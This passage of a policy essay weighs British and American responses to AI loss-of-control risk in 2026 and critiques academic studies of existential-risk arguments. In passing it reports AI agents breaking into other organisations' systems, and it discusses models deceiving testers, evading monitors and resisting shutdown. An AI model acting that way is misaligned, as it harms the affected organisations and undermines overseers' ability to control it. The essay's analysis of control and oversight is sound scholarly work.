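It is less clear how far British policy has changed. Narayan's September statement began with the ambition that Britain should develop, deploy and benefit from the most advanced AI. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced measures to protect the country. The journalist Ros Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

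A plan to deploy AI widely still depends on control as much as before, but ministers now say so. Parliament can therefore ask what they will do if control doesn't keep up.

### The United States in autumn 2026

President Trump's remarks changed within a few weeks. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord with the leading companies. According to the Washington Examiner, on 4 October he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

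In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI need careful management but that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation".

Trump went from dismissing the danger to describing it as something to manage. That change matters because a task force can do things that a president who saw only a hoax would never request. But his assumption that people will stay in control hardly changed. When he weighs guardrails against China's progress, he assumes that he can still add them later.

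Trump's condition makes sense only if the country that develops the most advanced AI first can also control it. If nobody could reliably do so, staying ahead of China would mean being the first to have an uncontrolled system.

Competition is the best explanation of the American case, since Trump named it himself. Industry influence fits too, because the accord is voluntary and lets companies hire their own auditors. The reasonable-bet explanation fits less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems when Trump spoke of a hoax. Still, a handful of remarks over about nine weeks is thin evidence, and a politician may speak differently to different audiences without having changed his mind.

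The British and American governments learned of the same incidents and reacted differently. Competition could explain the difference, because Britain is not close to leading the AI race and has less to lose by expressing doubt. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how much influence their government scientists have.

Burnham's proposed G20 agreement would be a better test of whether fear of falling behind keeps governments quiet about losing control of AI. If it does, they should speak more openly once their rivals have accepted the same limits. If they sign and their next strategies still omit the subject, copying and lock-in will look like better explanations.

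## Unstated assumptions in warnings about loss of control

People who warn that humanity may lose control of AI also make unstated assumptions, and these deserve the same scrutiny as the assumptions in national AI strategies. Some politicians now repeat the warnings. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke to the European Parliament about the "risk of extinction from AI", echoing a statement by the Center for AI Safety.

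### What 81 papers take for granted

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in academic work on existential risk from AI, roughly the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Bareis also co-wrote the study of four countries' AI strategies, so he has examined official optimism as well as the warnings.

On 27 September 2024 the three researchers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for papers that mention AI together with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that discuss "uncontrollable" or "rogue" AI. They found 233 and removed 45 duplicates. They then excluded 78 after reading the abstracts and another 29 during the full reading, which left 81. At least two of the researchers read each paper.

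Many of the papers measure AI against people, often by its success at games such as chess and Go. A considerable share also link loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness. One predicts that AI will develop motivations once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues object that it is unclear how more computing would produce a mind, and add that philosophers and neuroscientists have argued about this for decades.

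RAND's method of supposing a premise false also works for warnings about loss of control. If no machine ever becomes conscious, a warning that depends on machines fearing death fails, but many other warnings don't. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without being conscious, and OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face whether or not it felt anything. The argument in one paper in the sample, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, only requires AI to be better than people in strategically important areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Bareis and colleagues rightly call this an engineer's view of intelligence, but Dung's argument doesn't need a richer one.

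The papers also contain many forecasts. Several cite a survey in which experts on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. One author puts the chance of artificial general intelligence within a few years at 5%. Two others speculate that progress in language agents could cut the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers look objective, give forecasters the status of "experts" on the future, and create pressure on readers to act.

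A figure like 0.05% is far more precise than anyone's knowledge. But a forecast can be wrong in either direction. Negele and colleagues thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2040, which would make a forecast of 2061 too late, and a vague forecast would have hidden that disagreement.

The most damaging finding is that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, electricity, investment and politics that AI development depends on. They take it for granted that AI will become more capable, much as the national strategies that Bareis studied earlier take its arrival for granted. One exception is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that AI can keep improving itself at an accelerating rate, partly because transistors get harder to make as they shrink. Another author compares runaway AI to the corporate market, which already manipulates people in pursuit of a single goal, a return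 on capital.

This omission matters more for stronger warnings. Dung argues that AI *will* permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His argument assumes that society keeps building AI until that happens, so a chip shortage or a voter backlash could prove him wrong. The weaker claim that people *may* lose control if companies carry on as they are doesn't need that assumption.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that the risks described in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. This goes further than their evidence, which shows that many authors argued badly but not that the risks are implausible. They also assume that any attention to a distant danger takes attention away from present harms. That is true of a minister's speaking time, but incident reports and shutdown drills would help with both.

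### A 2024 search and the case in 2026

The sample shows fairly well how academics argued about existential risk before 2025, but it is a poor guide to the case for worrying about control today. All the papers predate the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, and at least one dates from 2015, so none covers the incidents of summer 2026.

The search terms narrow the sample further. A paper about models that deceive their testers would not appear unless it also used a phrase such as "existential risk". Much of the technical work is published as preprints, company reports and government test results, which these databases mostly don't cover. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that they missed some views, though they seem mainly to have critics of existential risk in mind. They chose peer-reviewed work because they expected better arguments there, which was reasonable, but they may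 not have examined the best arguments available.

Some of their criticisms hold up better today than others. Consciousness plays little part in current warnings. The EU's code defines loss of control without mentioning it, and Uuk and colleagues didn't include it among the eight dangerous properties they looked for. The complaint about missing social conditions no longer applies to the leading work, since Kulveit and colleagues base their whole argument on wages, taxes and votes. Thorstad's bottlenecks may still appear, but AI progress hasn't slowed so far.

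The criticism of probabilities is well founded, because nobody has a sound way to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. Bareis and colleagues also say that these futures can be neither proven nor disproven. That remains true of extinction, but researchers can now test some of the steps that would lead to it, such as whether a model can get past a monitor.

### One manifesto from each camp

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three groups that disagree about AI risk, using one text from each. For those who fear extinction, they chose *The Problem* (2025) by the long-established Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, they chose venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). For critical scholars, who concentrate on present harms such as surveillance and bias,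 they chose the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

The texts were compared on four questions: what future each describes, who wins and loses, what role science plays, and how much people can still change. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments halt or strictly limit its development. Andreessen thinks technology can solve every material problem if regulators stay out of the way. DAIR wants communities to help design technology and to be free to refuse it.

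Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps are deterministic and that this narrows the options governments consider. Each camp treats the future as settled unless people adopt its own remedy, whether global regulation, free markets or grassroots activism.

This uses the word "deterministic" too loosely. A doctor who tells a patient he will fall ill unless he stops smoking isn't a fatalist, and nearly every warning has this form. The charge is least fair to DAIR, which explicitly says people can reshape AI or reject it. A better complaint is that each camp presents its own remedy as the only one, a claim it ought to defend.

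One text can't represent a whole movement. Many people who worry about losing control of AI don't share MIRI's near-certainty, and some of them work for the companies MIRI wants to stop. Researchers also don't apply the labels consistently. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose Andreessen to represent opponents of the existential-risk agenda, but Bareis and colleagues list him among the people who helped move it to the centre of American policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their study as a snapshot and say they can't tell how such ideas reach policymakers.

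MIRI's proposed remedy, a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence, rests on assumptions of its own. It assumes that governments can control the developers, that enough time remains to build the switch, and that somebody will watch for cheating. The same three assumptions underlie Article 20 of the EU AI Act, where they concern AI systems rather than companies and countries. They may be easier to defend in MIRI's case, since data centres are large and do not act to conceal themselves. But MIRI's plan also requires states to cooperate, and a reader who doubts that they can has as much reason to doubt the plan as MIRI has to doubt the EU's.

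Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer what they call pragmatic governance, in which officials run small trials, record actual harms, and keep revising the rules. Their model is South Korea's response to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the government introduced measures quickly and corrected them as health data came in. This approach assumes that harm is gradual, as in a pandemic, when officials get new figures every day and can improve a policy after a bad week.

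They acknowledge that American nuclear regulators could learn from Three Mile Island and Fukushima, whereas people who fear a catastrophic loss of control think there would be no second chance. They answer that most AI failures so far have been observable and correctable, but they leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds, even though much of their case against MIRI depends on it.

### Two essays by company leaders

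Some people who warn about AI also sell it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) studies two optimistic essays from autumn 2024: *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Both essays mention risks, though neither is a warning, and Amodei says he had previously focused on risks.

Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays. Altman and Amodei *exempt themselves* from the usual criticism of hype. Amodei dislikes AI leaders who sound "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan. Both make advanced AI seem *inevitable*, as when Altman sums up decades of research and investment in the words "deep learning worked". They *acknowledge risks* without changing their forecasts. They barely mention their companies, but make them seem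 *indispensable* by describing a future that someone has to build.

Barkett's main point is that futures in which AI develops more slowly, or under other institutions, "are not argued against; they simply do not appear". This matters because a society would want the option of slower development if AI turned out to be difficult to control. A company leader who accepts the danger but treats the pace as fixed has ruled out that option without giving a reason.

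Two essays are weak evidence for Barkett's larger claim that the companies' position pushes their leaders towards this way of writing. Barkett admits that there is no comparable company that could serve as a counterexample and calls that absence "informative", but the lack of a test isn't evidence for the theory. It is also hard to see what Amodei could have written that would have counted against Barkett's interpretation. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of physical experiments and constraints from humans. Barkett grants that this is a real analytical effort, then interprets it as a way of making the optimism look careful. The study also doesn't examine readers, so it can't show that the essays persuaded anyone.

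### What the origin of a belief can prove

All these studies, including those of national strategies, face the same objection. It runs as follows:

1. Studies of this kind show where a belief came from, how people express it, or whom it serves.
2. None of this settles whether the belief is true.
3. Every belief about AI has an origin and serves somebody, including the beliefs of the people who do the studies.
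4. So the studies can't show that a strategy or a warning is wrong, and if they could, they would discredit their own authors too.

The genetic fallacy is the error of judging a claim solely by its origin, as the chapter *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) explains. A standard example is the argument that smoking bans must be bad because the Nazis introduced one. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that this argument fails because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful, so it doesn't matter who else opposed it. Similarly, if an off switch works in every realistic test, it doesn't matter that a minister believed it would work only because the minister's neighbours did.

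The origins of a belief matter more when independent evidence for it is scarce. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* describes arguments that infer a belief is probably true because its truth best explains why people hold it. For example, if ten captains separately report an island, the island probably exists. If nine of them turn out to have copied the tenth captain's chart, the evidence is much weaker, although the island may still exist.

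Dozens of governments assume that AI will stay controllable. Their agreement would be some evidence if each had looked into the question, but some seem to have copied others. Similarly, many scientists have signed warnings about extinction, and their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached that view separately than if they all read the same few books. Bareis and colleagues found that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was a key reference in their sample.

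*The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advises readers to be suspicious of such arguments when they target a belief the reader already dislikes. Bareis and colleagues recommend asking whether authors who warn about AI have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to it. One could ask the same about Bareis and colleagues, since a German ministry funded their work and they call for more of the social science that their own methods come from. But nobody should reject their review because of these interests, and the same applies to the work of the people they criticise.

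Bacchi built a safeguard against this into her method, but analysts often skip it. In *Questioning self-problematisation*, Bacchi (2026) recounts that she told researchers in her 2009 book to apply her questions to their own proposals. She didn't number the instruction, because it wasn't a question, and researchers tended to miss it. In 2016 she made it "Step 7", but people then treated it as an optional extra at the end. In *Applying WPR to WPR*, Bacchi (2023) examines the method itself in the same way and concedes that giving people a list of questions also means telling them how they ought to think.

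The best reply to the objection is that these studies can show that somebody ruled out an option without arguing against it, and they don't need to show that anything is false. The STEPS Centre, a British research centre, similarly argues for studying imaginaries because people can debate competing visions once they can see them. If a government calls AI inevitable, a study can point out that the government never considered adopting AI more slowly in hospitals. The government then has to give a reason, which may be a good one.

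This reply defends the method but limits the conclusions it can support. No document can cover every alternative, and its writers needn't explain why they left out unrealistic ones. An analyst therefore has to show that the missing option was realistic and that choosing it would have changed the plan. Even then, the option may be worse than what the government chose.

### A concept that covers too much

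Scholars also complain that the term "sociotechnical imaginary" is applied to almost anything. Hendriks and colleagues reviewed 306 articles that use it, in 150 journals, on subjects from egg donation to cattle breeding. They welcome much of this variety but warn that repeated use can separate the concept from its underlying theory. Fewer than ten of the articles study past imaginaries, which is a limitation because it is easier to judge whether a vision lasts after a few decades.

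Rudek (2021) notes in *Capturing the invisible. Sociotechnical imaginaries of energy. The critical overview* that the definition of sociotechnical imaginaries doesn't explain how a vision comes to be collectively held, or why one vision wins and another stays marginal. Carrigan finds it unclear who possesses an imaginary and whether it is a single thing. Bacchi worries that phrases like "the American sociotechnical imagination" make a divided country sound united, and that scholars treat imaginaries as things that act by themselves. In *Overcoming Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, a call for conference papers, Maxigas and ten Oever say that the concept has reached its explanatory limits because it takes too little account of who holds power over infrastructure.

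Writing about AI, Oldenburg and Papyshev describe imaginaries as "rhetorical frames", although scholars at Harvard distinguish the two. Andreessen's manifesto is one man's vision, so by the Harvard STS Program's test it is an imaginary only if others have taken it up. Barkett is more careful and calls the company leaders' vision an "imaginary-in-formation".

The usual definition of an imaginary requires a desirable future, so a warning about extinction may not count as one. Rudek quotes a passage in which Jasanoff and Kim extend the definition to "resistance against the undesirable", which would cover such warnings. But it would then also cover nearly any strong opinion about technology with some institutional backing. Calling the belief in control an imaginary is informative only if the analyst also says who holds it, which budgets and agencies support it, and who disagrees.

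### Putting both sides' premises next to each other

A fair comparison has to cover what people who expect control to last and people who expect to lose it are each assuming, and what would change their minds. The table gives simplified versions of both cases.

| Side | Premise | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Control will last | Tests reveal dangerous behaviour before it does harm | Serious harm from models that had passed careful tests |
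| Control will last | People can step in when something goes wrong | Drills in which staff can't stop a system or do its work themselves |
| Control will last | Safeguards keep up with AI's abilities | Monitors catch a falling share of deliberately planted misbehaviour |
| Control will be lost | AI becomes able to evade correction | Abilities level off for years despite heavy spending |
| Control will be lost | Capable AI tends to act against human control | Newer models accept shutdown more reliably, in tests they can't recognise |
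| Control will be lost | Safeguards fall behind | Monitors catch a steady or rising share of planted misbehaviour |
| Control will be lost | Society doesn't stop the process in time | Governments or companies halt a risky system at great cost to themselves |

People who warn about loss of control and those who doubt them can both explain away results they dislike. If a model behaves well in a test, the first group can say that it was pretending, and if it behaves badly, the second can say that the test was contrived. The two sides should therefore agree on the test before anyone runs it. A test for deliberately planted misbehaviour is a good place to start, because the testers know how much there is to find and the result could count against either side. They would also need to agree on how many model generations to follow, since a single result could be luck.
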